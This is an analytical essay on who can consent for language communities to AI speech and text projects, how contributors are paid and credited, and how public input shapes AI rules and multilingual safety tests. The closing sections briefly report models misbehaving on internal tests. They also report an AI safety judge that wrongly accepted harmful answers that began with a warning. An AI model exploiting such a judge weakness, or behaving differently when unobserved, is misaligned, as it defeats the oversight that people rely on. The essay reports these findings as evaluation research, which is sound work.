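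Many Indigenous towns in Oaxaca make collective decisions in communal assemblies. An assembly in the Mixe town of Ayutla might refuse to let a company record there, but Mixe speakers elsewhere have their own assemblies, and people who have moved away may be unable to attend. In neighbouring Chiapas, Rising Voices, which supports digital language activists, brought together 15 speakers of Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol in May 2026 to discuss whether and how they wanted to engage with AI. A group like this can start a wider debate, but it cannot decide on behalf of everyone who speaks the three languages, which together have more than a million speakers.

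### The closure of the Greenlandic Wikipedia

The Greenlandic Wikipedia closed in 2025 after people filled it with poor machine translations. Kenneth Wehr, the site's administrator and a German who had studied Greenlandic, found that people who did not speak the language had written nearly all of its articles. He deleted much of the material and eventually asked for the site to close. The language committee of Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, agreed.

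Bad Wikipedia articles can cause harm beyond the site because AI developers train models on Wikipedia, especially for languages with little other text online. A model trained on faulty Greenlandic may produce more of it, which someone can then post as a new article.

Neither Wehr nor the committee had a mandate from Greenlandic speakers, but neither did the people who posted the machine translations. Greenland has an official language secretariat, Oqaasileriffik, but Wikimedia's rules did not require its consent. If outsiders can publish bad Greenlandic without permission, it would be odd if only an official body could take it down.

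The closure stopped new articles from appearing, but it could not remove old text from copies people had already downloaded or from models trained on it. Speakers also lost a place to build a better encyclopedia, though Wikimedia usually lets volunteers rebuild a closed edition on a separate site.

### Comparing mandates

| Case | Who authorised the decision-makers? | To whom do they answer? | Who may be left out? | Did a refusal take effect? |
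|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's speech recognition | Five tribes and the 2013 meeting | The tribes' trustees, and the government as funder | Speakers of other dialects; members living elsewhere | Yes, for its own models and data |
| RNZ archive | RNZ and Ngā Taonga, which consulted Māori | The boards of each organisation | Families the consultation missed | The parties set limits; no refusal reported |
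| Waikato-Maniapoto voice | Katipa for her own voice; her tribes' role is under discussion | Not yet settled | Speakers of the dialect from other tribes | Keegan has withheld the model from public release |
| Elders described by Chair | Family and custom | No formal body | Younger speakers | Only if the project agrees to stop |
| Mixe assemblies | Members of each town | The town | Other towns; people who have moved away | No case reported |
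| Chiapas activists | No formal mandate | No formal body | Most speakers of the three languages | They held a discussion, not a vote |
| Greenlandic Wikipedia | Wikimedia | Wikimedia | Most Greenlandic speakers | Yes for the site, no for existing copies |

Refusals took effect where the people refusing controlled a website, a model or the recordings. A refusal could succeed without speakers' support, and that support was not enough on its own. For example, Wikimedia's committee could close a site without a mandate from Greenlanders. Elders with strong local support may be unable to stop a company from recording willing speakers in the next village.

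### Dialects, migrants and borders

About 84% of the members of Te Hiku's five tribes live outside the Far North, according to 2021 figures from New Zealand's statistics agency. Te Hiku's online archive gives them access to recordings, but not necessarily a say in how Te Hiku uses those recordings. Meetings at a northern marae favour people who live nearby. This is arguably reasonable, because the tools are meant to reflect the region's speech. But a tribal member learning Māori in Auckland may rely on the tools much more than a fluent elder in the north does.

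A body can avoid claiming too much authority by approving a system only for its own dialect. Keegan hopes that other tribes will reuse the Waikato method, and eventually wants separate language models for groups such as Maniapoto and Tūhoe. This would give each group more control, but a language model usually needs far more text than one tribe is likely to have, whereas a synthetic voice needs only a few hours of speech.

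Speakers may also differ in ways unrelated to region or tribe. Chair cites a project by the University of Ghana and Google that collected recordings from people with non-standard speech. A chief or language council could approve a dataset that covered every dialect but still left these people out.

National borders create another problem for Chair's language councils. Hausa speakers live in Nigeria, Niger and other countries. A Nigerian council could approve recordings made in Kano but would have no authority in Niger. A model trained on those recordings would still work to some extent for Hausa speakers in Niger, so the council's decision could affect them too.

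Permission can also matter across related languages. In *Text-to-speech on Edge Devices for te Reo Māori and ‘Ōlelo Hawaiʻi*, Keith, Leoni and colleagues (2024) trained a synthetic voice on Spanish, adapted it to Māori and then adapted it to Hawaiian with just 58 minutes of Hawaiian speech. The Hawaiian voice therefore also depended on recordings by Māori speakers. Hina Puamohala Kneubuhl of the Hawaiian organisation Awaiaulu prepared and recorded the Hawaiian material and co-wrote the paper. A reviewer noticed that some longer Hawaiian words were stressed in a more Māori way, so the people judging a system need to know where its training data came from.

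### Can a refusal deprive other speakers?

Keith and colleagues wanted to help two people in particular. One was a woman who could not speak and wanted to communicate with her family and friends in Māori. The other was a legally blind man who studied Hawaiian but had no tool that could read it to him. An organisation for blind Māori had reported that people were using Spanish screen readers for Māori text, because some sounds and spellings are similar. If everyone with suitable recordings had refused to share them, these people would have had to keep using such workarounds or switch to English.

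The people who refuse a system may be fluent speakers who do not need it, while disabled people and learners lose the most by going without it. This is a serious objection to giving any group a veto over AI systems for a language.

A refusal usually covers only certain recordings, and other speakers can make their own. Te Hiku's control of its northern voice did not stop the Waikato team from making its own, which needed less than eight hours of speech from one person. But the team also had a university's support, money from Google and donated hosting. In a language with only a few elderly speakers, there may be nobody else to record.

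A community that refuses a project can agree to it later, but it cannot recall recordings that companies have already copied, so it makes sense to be cautious while people are undecided. However, speakers die while a community waits, and their grandchildren may wish that someone had recorded them.

Marco Martínez, a Mixe activist whom AIthropology Lab cites, rejects the idea that a language revives when an AI system learns it. He thinks language planning and passing the language on to children matter more, and he sees little point in including a language in software its speakers do not own. This is a good reply to companies that promise to save languages, but it does not meet the needs of the woman who wanted to talk to her family in Māori.

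Limiting how people use a system, rather than refusing it, could resolve some of these conflicts. Keith and colleagues' Māori voice runs on the user's device without an internet connection, so a community could allow it for disabled people while keeping the original recordings private. Projects could also treat different kinds of material separately. Elders have a strong claim to control recordings of their own voices and of stories that custom restricts, but a weaker claim to stop an adult grandchild from recording everyday conversation.

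A system trained on the grandchild's recordings could still affect the elders, since it might help someone monitor their phone calls. Keeping the system on a community server and allowing only agreed uses would reduce this risk. But someone would have to run the server and decide who may use it, which is difficult in a community that has not agreed on who can speak for it.

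## Who does the work, and who gains?

Control over a language matters most when someone can gain from it. Critics often call AI projects extractive, meaning that a community supplies data, labour or knowledge while others get control and most of the gain. This charge combines several claims, and some may be true of a project while others are not.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
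| Developers took data without consent | Where the recordings came from and what the speakers agreed to |
| Workers received low pay | Hourly earnings, counting unpaid time, compared with local wages |
| Contributors received no credit | Author lists, acknowledgements and contributors' own wishes |
| Speakers got no usable product | Error rates on everyday speech and numbers of regular users |
| Outsiders took the market | Customers or sales that local firms lost |

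### Whisper and the question of consent

OpenAI released Whisper, a free speech recognition model, in September 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Four people from Te Hiku Media's Papa Reo project soon objected in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They agreed that a single model for many languages was a ground-breaking step, but asked where the Indigenous audio had come from. OpenAI had listed 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian, according to an extract in the teaching page *Cultural Case Study*.

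Te Hiku builds Māori speech recognition itself, so its complaint was about permission. Mahelona and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had scraped the audio from the web, and doubted that the company had the right to use it or release a model based on it. They also warned that governments could adapt Whisper to monitor Indigenous groups. In their view, only Māori should sell Māori language services, because non-Māori had once tried to wipe out the language.

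OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment for Context's 2023 news report *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. In *Māori language governance & removal* on Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed that the developers consult Māori and retrain Whisper without the Māori language. Sanchit Gandhi, who was not speaking for OpenAI, replied that only OpenAI had the training data and could do this.

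Gandhi suggested that developers using Whisper could set the probability of Māori to zero. Whisper predicts the language of a recording before transcribing it in that language, so with this change it would never transcribe Māori. But every developer would have to make the change separately, and the model would keep whatever it had learned from the recordings. Mahelona replied that Te Hiku wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how Whisper's developers had obtained it, and was not asking for access to it.

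The claim about consent is well supported, because a company that gathers audio from the open web does not ask each speaker first. The amount of Māori speech is less certain. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on Whisper, reports that the model translated Welsh badly despite having about 9,000 hours of training data labeled as Welsh. Most of that data was English audio with English captions that OpenAI's software had mislabeled. The same error could have inflated the Māori figure.

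Whisper's results for Māori are consistent with this. Its best version at the time got 38.5% of Māori words wrong on a test of read sentences. Te Hiku reached about 10% on its own test, after a campaign that collected just over 300 hours of speech. The comparison is only suggestive because the tests and models differ. Even if the true figure were smaller, the question about permission would remain.

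*OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Best of AI's summary of the essay, adds that Te Hiku trained Whisper further on its own recordings and got much better transcripts, with punctuation. Te Hiku still decided not to use the model in its products because it objected on ethical grounds to how OpenAI had made it. A community with no software of its own might find it harder to give up such a useful tool.

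### How Meta recruited speakers

Meta took a different approach for part of the data behind Omnilingual ASR, its 1,600-language speech recognition project from November 2025. The paper *Omnilingual ASR* says the company hired vendors and worked with local organisations, which recruited and paid native speakers, often in remote areas. Meta planned to record ten people for an hour each in 350 to 400 languages. In some languages the recruiters could not find ten people in time, so the people they found recorded more.

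Speakers answered questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances. Vendors had more than 1,500 questions to choose from, so speakers could skip any they disliked. One speaker began by imagining life as a bird and ended by describing how local birds nest. Speakers had more freedom over content than people reading set sentences, but Meta had planned the work and decided its purpose. On the Hula project's five-level scale, this work is closest to level 2, like Samiksha.

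When speakers could not write their language comfortably or lacked a device with the right letters, typists prepared the transcripts or someone digitised handwritten notes later. For 206 languages, Meta asked speakers recruited by a second vendor to check a small sample, and they found recordings filed under the wrong language in 20 of those languages. A company working at this scale can easily mislabel a language and needs speakers to catch the mistake.

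Recordings that Meta commissioned, or that came from projects it supported, make up 7% to 10% of the transcribed speech that Omnilingual ASR was trained on. Meta commissioned about 3,350 hours. Another 9,250 came from the supported projects, including African Next Voices, the programme behind the South African collection Swivuriso. The percentages are approximate because the categories in Meta's list of transcribed speech add up to 177,700 hours, while the printed total is 120,710.

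The model had first learned general patterns from 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, including a large internal collection. Te Hiku's questions to OpenAI about where its audio came from also apply to this collection, and paying some speakers does not show that the others agreed to the use of their recordings.

Meta released the models and the commissioned recordings, but its list of released material does not include the internal collection. Anyone, including Meta's competitors, can therefore use what the paid speakers recorded, but only Meta has the full set of audio.

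The paid recordings were much more useful than their share of the hours suggests. Meta trained one model with the new data, which came from its own vendors and a Mozilla fund it supported, and another model without that data. In languages that only the new data covered, adding it cut the share of wrong characters from 47% to 23%. In 13 languages that other sources also covered, the share fell from 39% to 12%, probably because the new recordings contained natural speech in noisy places.

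### Differences in accuracy between languages

Meta reports character error rates, which count wrong letters rather than wrong words. Its quality threshold is a rate of 10% or less.

| Transcribed speech per language | Languages | Average character error rate | Languages below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | Under 5% | 841 (95%) |
| Under 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 195 (36%) |

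Even a character error rate of 10% can spoil many words, because one wrong letter can be enough to spoil a word. If errors fell at random, about 41% of five-letter words would contain at least one error at that rate, and 63% at a rate of 18%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true shares are probably lower. Such a transcript might still help someone search an archive, but a nurse could not safely rely on it for a patient's record.

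Error rates also vary by language group. They averaged 2.0% for languages of the Amazon basin and 11.8% for the Afro-Asiatic group, which includes Hausa, Amharic and Tamazight. This gap may partly reflect differences between the tests, because some languages have only clean recordings by a few readers, often of religious text. A related Meta model averaged 3.1% on one such collection and 20.8% on spontaneous speech that Meta had commissioned, so a low error rate on religious readings is poor evidence that the software will understand everyday speech.

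People can improve the model's results for a single language by training it further. Meta's researchers did this with small versions of the model for 11 languages, using five to ten hours of speech for each. For Aja, spoken in Benin and Togo, the smallest version's error rate fell from 22% to 8%, close to that of a model more than 20 times its size. The small version can run on cheap devices. The extra training took an hour on 32 graphics processors. Few villages have that hardware, but a university or start-up could rent it.

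### What Meta's researchers concede about power

Meta's researchers acknowledge that paying contributors does not determine who has power over the data. Some communities may prefer to volunteer, while others may feel financial pressure to take part. The researchers say they saw no such pressure but acknowledge it could happen. They also warn that someone could use the system for surveillance or unwanted moderation, and they call for continuing dialogue and shared governance instead of a one-time handover of technology.

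They defend building the system by arguing that doing nothing is also a choice. Without speech recognition, people cannot search oral archives, and younger speakers may switch to languages that have digital tools. This is a strong argument for building something, but a weaker one for Meta making the main decisions, because a company could fund the same work and let local organisations decide what to release.

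Credit was also uneven. The paper's named authors are mostly Meta researchers, with a few from universities, whereas all the unpaid annotators of MasakhaNER became authors. Listing thousands of speakers as authors would be impractical, and Meta had asked them to leave personal details out of their recordings. It would be easier to let each local organisation choose how to name itself and its contributors in the released dataset.

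### Why Awal collected so little

Tamazight, also called Amazigh or Berber, has more than 40 million speakers, mostly in North Africa. Over 100,000 of them live in Catalonia, where three non-profit organisations launched Awal in January 2024 to collect translations and recordings from volunteers. *Awal* (Öktem and Boudichat, 2025) reports 6,421 translation pairs and three hours of speech after 18 months. Of 286 registered users, 66 had contributed a translation, and other users had approved only about a third of the pairs. More than 3,500 of the translations came from one weekend event in February 2024.

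Volunteers earned points and a place on a leaderboard for contributing, but people at workshops often said that they did not "write correctly". Many had never learned Tifinagh, the official script in Morocco. Some wrote Tamazight in Latin letters to their families every day and still thought their writing was not good enough for a public database. Most contributions therefore came from linguists, researchers and activists, who had the training and a reason to care about digital tools.

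Speakers also disagreed about which Tamazight to write. The standard Moroccan form was unfamiliar to many people who had learned the language at home while living abroad. Awal let contributors label their dialect, but some academics thought the platform should have no such labels. Younger speakers often mixed in words from Arabic or European languages, and finding Amazigh equivalents could take research. Promotional material was mostly in Catalan, so it reached few people in Morocco, France or Belgium.

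Awal collected only a small amount of speech through Mozilla's Common Voice, where people read sentences aloud from a screen. Fluent speakers don't need to write to talk, but this method again excluded anyone who could not read Tifinagh. Meta's speakers answered questions in their own words, and in some cases a recruiter read the questions to them. Öktem and Boudichat observed that elderly women abroad kept purer dialects than younger people. A project that asked these women to talk about their lives would probably collect better Tamazight from them than one that asked them to type.

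Awal is therefore poor evidence that volunteers produce less than paid workers. The Hula volunteers, who were offered tiny prizes, produced almost twice as many translations as Awal's did. Te Hiku's ten-day campaign, helped by a broadcaster people already knew, collected about 100 times as much speech as Awal. A familiar organiser and a task that suits people's skills may matter as much as money.

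For now, Öktem and Boudichat want to focus on academics and activists while helping other speakers gain confidence in writing. They also propose letting people contribute by voice on the main platform. Relying on specialists should produce text faster, but the resulting software may work best for people who write like specialists.

### Pay and royalties at Karya

Pay allows people who cannot afford to volunteer to take part. Karya, the Indian data company that helps run Samiksha, has advertised a minimum of $5 an hour, nearly 20 times India's minimum wage. It also promises workers royalties when it resells data they have made.

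There is some independent evidence of these earnings. For *The Workers Behind AI Rarely See Its Rewards* (2023), the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo visited workers in Karnataka. One of them, a 30-year-old teacher named Chandrika, had received 2,570 rupees (about $31) for around six hours of reading Kannada aloud, or about $5.20 an hour. After bus fares to school, she earned about 2,570 rupees in a month of teaching.

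The published rates for rating chatbot answers look lower. Pariksha's rate of 10 rupees for about five minutes' work comes to 120 rupees an hour, or roughly $1.45 at 2024 exchange rates. Over an eight-hour day, that is more than five times India's national floor wage of 178 rupees a day, but it is less than a third of the advertised minimum of $5 an hour. To earn that minimum, a worker would have had to finish an item every 87 seconds at Pariksha's rate, or every three minutes, just under, at Samiksha's rate of 20 rupees per rating task.

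The five-minute figure may be a cautious estimate, and some people surely worked faster. But paying by the item rewards workers for hurrying, which is a problem when the job is to judge health advice carefully. Paying by the hour, or basing the rate per item on measured working times, would give them less reason to rush.

A good hourly rate also does not guarantee a good income. Chandrika's six hours were spread over several days, and a language company needs a limited number of recordings from each person. Karya's work can pay a bill or provide some savings, but workers cannot rely on it for a year's income unless the tasks continue.

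Royalties could provide income after the tasks end, but only if somebody buys the data again. A client may insist on exclusive use, which would prevent a second sale. If a project publishes its data for free, companies have little reason to buy it. Workers could be better off with higher pay upfront than with a share of sales that may never happen. A promise of royalties is therefore weak evidence of fair treatment until the company reports how much it has paid, to how many people and for which datasets.

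### Archives left unused

Ife Adebara, a researcher at the University of Alberta and a co-author of *Omnilingual ASR*, uses the term "language data flaring" for language data that nobody uses. Debates about extraction usually focus instead on data that somebody took. The term refers to oil companies' practice of burning the natural gas that comes up with their oil, often because they have not built the pipes to capture it. Similarly, archives can hold years of text and recordings in African languages without any benefit to the people who speak those languages.

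Such material could substantially reduce speech recognition errors. Across the languages OpenAI tested, Whisper's word error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in transcribed training speech. If a single language followed the same trend, a broadcaster that raised its transcribed speech from 10 hours to 160 would halve the errors. Recordings without transcripts also have some value, because models can learn the general sounds of a language from audio alone.

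Putting unused archives online makes them useful to local researchers, but also exposes them to extraction by any company with a web crawler. Te Hiku avoided this by building its own platform, Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"). It did so because the global platforms' terms required it to sign over certain rights. According to NVIDIA, the platform holds about 1,000 hours of speech from native speakers, some of them born in the late nineteenth century, and around 20 Māori radio stations use it. Te Hiku benefited from its archive without giving the recordings away, but it needed technical staff and years of funding to do so.

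The comparison with gas has limits because a recording, unlike burnt gas, can still be useful in 20 years if someone looks after it. Some recordings are also unused for good reason. Speakers may have meant a ceremony or family story for particular listeners, and the Kanien'kéha community held back recordings of people who had died. Adebara's idea works best for material that its speakers want used but nobody has paid to preserve. Paying to digitise and catalogue this material would help more than a stricter licence.

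### Do speakers gain more from large companies?

A defender of large companies could accept much of this criticism and still argue that speakers benefit overall. Omnilingual ASR added more than 500 languages that no speech recognition system had covered. At the pace of most local projects, covering many of these would have taken decades. The models are free to download, and people can add a new language to one of them with a few transcribed recordings. Given ten examples per language, that model got an average of 14% of characters wrong in 32 languages that Meta had left out of training, compared with 26% for the better of two ordinary models.

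A speech recognition system can officially support a language but transcribe it very badly. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, the best version of Whisper had word error rates of 89% in Hausa, 95% in Yoruba and 121% in Shona. The rate can exceed 100% because the software adds words that nobody said. With so many errors, Shona speakers gained nothing from having their language listed as supported. Omnilingual ASR is much better, with a lower error rate than a later version of Whisper in 65 of 81 languages, so the case for large models was stronger by late 2025.

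There is less evidence about actual use. Meta's researchers report that health workers in Nigeria are using the system to transcribe Hausa in community clinics, with the aim of improving records and care. This is a real use in an underserved language, but it isn't evidence that care has improved. Download counts don't establish use in underserved languages either. According to mmitchell, the most popular version of Whisper on Hugging Face was a small model that works only in English.

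Google Translate's Tamazight translations were poor at first, and Öktem and Boudichat credit community feedback with gradually improving them. Tamazight speakers got a free tool, and Google got free corrections from people who knew the language. Whether this exchange was fair depends on how many speakers use the tool, which we cannot infer from the improvement in quality.

Large and local models are also not strict alternatives. Awal is adapting open models to Tamazight, and Lelapa AI improved an existing recogniser with isiXhosa recordings. Meta needed thousands of paid speakers to cover its new languages. A good outcome for many communities would be to adapt a large company's free model and run their own version, as long as they can keep their recordings private.

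This arrangement doesn't resolve the claim about lost markets. A free model makes it harder for a local firm to charge for basic transcription, and Te Hiku fears that outsiders will profit from selling Māori back to Māori. The reasoning is sound, but Okorie and Omino's story about the translation tool only illustrates it. Free models can also save start-ups the cost of building their own. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to follow local language companies before and after a big release.

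### Token participation

Community involvement can become a way to make a project look fair. Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned about this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They point out that machine learning already depends on many participants, including people who label images for a few cents or identify traffic lights to prove that they are human. These people contribute to the system without having any influence over it.

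Sloane and colleagues distinguish this labour from consultation, in which designers ask people for their views at certain points, and from participation as justice, which rests on long relationships and more equal power. They worry that a company will pay for an hour of speech, or hold a workshop, and then describe the result as if the community had shared in the decisions, though they do not reject labour or consultation. They want developers to recognise participation as work that requires consent and pay, and to make it long-term and suited to its setting.

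By this standard, Meta treated its speakers as paid workers, which is better than treating them as a free resource. But calling the whole system community-led would be misleading, because the speakers had no vote on its release. Samiksha's partner organisations shaped the topics through consultation but were not paid for it. Even Awal, which came from groups that promote Tamazight, had only 66 people contributing translations, so its organisers would be unwise to claim to represent 40 million people.

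A simple test of community participation is whether it changed any decisions. Te Hiku's language specialists stopped the release of a speech model, and Dholuo contributors chose their own licence. If a developer cannot name a decision that a community changed, the community's role was probably limited to labour or public relations.

### What would be a fair return?

Speakers who record or check data should receive fair pay for their time, whether or not the product succeeds. That pay does not cover later use, and a company may use an hour of speech for many years. Benefit-sharing clauses in community licences are meant to address this, but somebody still has to decide how large the share should be.

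A royalty based on hours of recordings would pay speakers very little, because Meta's commissioned recordings make up less than 0.1% of the 4.3 million hours used to train Omnilingual ASR. But in the languages that only the new recordings covered, these and the Mozilla-funded recordings together halved errors. A royalty based on improvement in a speaker's own language would be much larger and arguably fairer, but harder to calculate, because the company would have to train a second model without the recordings.

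A free model brings in no direct sales to share, so the return may have to take another form. Meta could, for example, pay to adapt the small model to each language. If renting a graphics processor cost $3 an hour, the hour of training on 32 of them would cost about $100. Doing this for all 546 languages with under ten hours of speech would cost around $52,000, a trivial sum for Meta, so the cost of computing is no reason to leave them with the general version. However, many of these languages may have too little data for the method to work as well as it did for Aja, and paying speakers to test each model would cost far more than the computing.

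Other communities may value control more than services or money. Peter-Lucas Jones told Context that Te Hiku had turned down offers from several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. Michael Running Wolf, the founder of the non-profit Indigenous in AI, suggested a data cooperative that would pay communities and speed up research. He noted that Native American tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations but not beyond them.

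Individual speakers and the wider community can also have different claims. A woman who records her voice for a day has earned a wage. Other speakers of her language did none of that work, but they have an interest in how the software will affect them. Paying all the income to her would ignore them, and paying it all to a tribal council or language body could leave her with nothing. A project could pay contributors directly and put any later income into teaching the language or into building and repairing tools for it. It would need to agree on this with speakers before recording starts, because they have much less bargaining power afterwards.

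## Would the same approach work for overseeing AI alignment?

Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Overseeing it involves three tasks: stating how a model should behave, testing how it behaves in each language, and finding out whether it behaves differently when nobody is watching. Speaker communities already take part in testing, and they have corrected translated tests and held back a faulty speech model. Members of the public have also helped to write rules for chatbots, mostly in experiments that companies ran. Finding out whether a model behaves differently when unobserved has so far been a job for specialists who can examine the inside of the model.

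### Rules written by 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, one of the partners in Samiksha, asked members of the American public to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues trained a model on the result, as they describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They used Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model first learns from answers that software has revised to fit the principles. A language model acting as a grader then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and training makes that kind of answer more likely.

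The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people who had not read about or discussed generative AI. On Polis, an online platform for large discussions, participants voted on short statements and added their own. The published statements are in English. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 each. Moderators left 275 statements in place, and the researchers chose among these with a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, so the measure was:

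consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The lowest score among the statements the researchers kept was about 0.72, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. Group A had nearly two-thirds of the voters. If 95% of group A and 30% of group B had agreed with a statement, it would have had 72% support overall but a score of 0.29, and the researchers would have dropped it.

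*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The consensus measure partly addresses this, because a large minority with distinct opinions could block a statement, but it gives a small language community much less protection. If speakers of one language made up 2% of each group and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score 0.96, as high as any in the experiment.

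The researchers trained two small versions of Claude, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's own. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the experiment, the models did equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less stereotyping in all nine categories of a bias test, especially towards disabled people. The public had put more emphasis on accessibility, which may explain that result.

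The experiment shows that ordinary people can write rules that change a model without making it less capable. It gives little evidence about whether the model followed any particular rule, because Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly. In early 2025, *C3AI* noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle in its constitution.

The organisers also had considerable control over the text. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, under criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed some for technical reasons, including a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model could not do. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3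 models.

A community that wanted to repeat the exercise would also need engineers. The team's first attempts produced a chatbot that answered "hey" by apologizing for its harmful previous responses. The team doubted that it could have trained the models without working very closely with the people who invented the method.

### Focus groups and a survey in 19 countries

People in small groups can explain their reasons in more detail than voters on a website. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States. The participants were women, Latino, African American or Southeast Asian, spoke fluent English and were paid $75 an hour to take part. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, chose the chatbot answers for discussion and turned the participants' comments into 38 rules.

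Ten of these rules called for impartiality, which the Claude rules that the team used for comparison did not cover. In the discussions, participants also shared knowledge that a developer might lack. For example, a chatbot attributed the small number of African Americans in technology to poor access to computers. A participant called this answer "partly correct" but said it left out the worse services that states provide to Black schools.

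The Claude rules cover existential risk and the long-term abilities of AI, but the focus groups never raised either. This is weak evidence that participants did not care about these topics. Bergman and colleagues had shown the participants short, ambiguous exchanges about matters such as scholarships and the wage gap, and people naturally commented on those. The researchers did not train a model on the rules drawn from the focus groups, so the effect of those rules on behaviour is unknown.

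OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used a larger and more international group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed between five and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, so the other 18 countries averaged around 37 people each. Participants could write their explanations in their own language, but they had to be able to read English, which excluded Kenyans who speak only Dholuo, for example.

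A language model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and software turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

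Recruiting more people in proportion to population would not give speakers of small languages a say. A representative sample of 1,000 people worldwide would include about two isiXhosa speakers and have about a 1 in 800 chance of including a Hula speaker. To learn what Hula speakers want, a company would have to approach them separately.

Anthropic has since consulted groups instead of random samples. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes its talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one conversation, scholars of character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before consequential actions, and misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests.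 Anthropic does not yet know whether the reminder or the pause made the difference. The example shows that outsiders can contribute research ideas as well as rules, but the company still decided what to try.

### Who can overrule the public?

In all these projects, the company or its partners made the final decisions. OpenAI defends this by pointing to risks that were "not directly observable" in its data. A person who reviews one political message can judge whether it is fair, but cannot see what would happen if someone sent a million versions to different voters. Bergman and colleagues add that a community may prefer a rule that conflicts with human rights, and that experts may then be needed to correct it.

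These are good reasons not to treat a survey as binding, but they don't explain why a company should make the final decision. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks external reviewers for their feedback and lists several Claude models among its authors. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, from the California Law Review, objects that the document places Anthropic above everyone else who gives Claude instructions. It also argues that the document's thoroughness makes questions look settled when legislatures and the public should still be debating them. A company could reply that it is responsible for its product and must train it on something while legislatures debate.

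Governments and communities that build their own models can give the public more authority. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a procedure for national models, with Denmark as the main example. They want any participatory project to state whether the public is giving advice or making binding decisions. A deliberative body would revise the constitution regularly and give each provision one of these labels:

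- **Settled.** The body agrees, and the provision becomes a rule.
- **Contested.** People still disagree after an informed discussion, so the constitution records both the main version and the minority's.
- **Underdetermined.** The constitution leaves the matter open until someone knows where and how the model will operate.

A disagreement would count as contested only if it concerned values rather than facts and divided groups rather than individuals. For example, speakers of a language might disagree about whether a chatbot should retell stories that custom restricts to certain listeners. The minority's version would stay in the document, where a later review could adopt it. The same body would write both versions, because less experienced drafters would probably write a worse minority text. A written record would also show whether the same group lost every time.

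Beltoft and colleagues tested the proposal only in a computer simulation. The constitution remained stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as well-intentioned people held three-quarters of the seats on the deliberative body. The choice of members therefore matters a great deal, and many language communities have no accepted way to choose them. The proposal also assumes that training can make a model follow the finished constitution.

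### Safety tests in ten languages

A model can follow a rule in English and break it in another language, and safeguards can be weaker in languages with little data. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found some evidence that safety training in English carries over, but concluded that developers still need to work directly in other languages. In a 2025 survey of multilingual safety research, Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers and concluded that researchers have paid the problem too little attention. They found that most safety research concerned English, and that even large languages such as Mandarin received little study.

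Government institutes have begun to test models in more languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by an international network of AI safety institutes and similar public bodies. Singapore led the work, and Kenya took part. The institutes tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. People and software translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and crime, and native speakers checked the translations.

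People then judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. On average, they accepted about 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, though both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages. The institutes ran most of the tests only once, had few reviewers per language and tested models that are much weaker than newer ones, so the figures are more useful for improving test methods than for describing current models.

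An AI judge also scored the answers. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four languages. People had accepted most of the answers, so a judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with them about 79% of the time. Agreement of 81% in Japanese is therefore poor evidence that the judge could recognise a bad answer. The high acceptance rate also makes these results hard to compare with the Samiksha pilot, where Hamna and colleagues found very weak correlations between speakers and AI judges.

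The judge's most common mistake, and a serious one, was to accept an answer because it began with a warning, even though the answer went on to provide the harmful information. People who read the whole answer noticed the contradiction. This mistake also occurred in English, so catching it requires careful reading as well as knowledge of the language.

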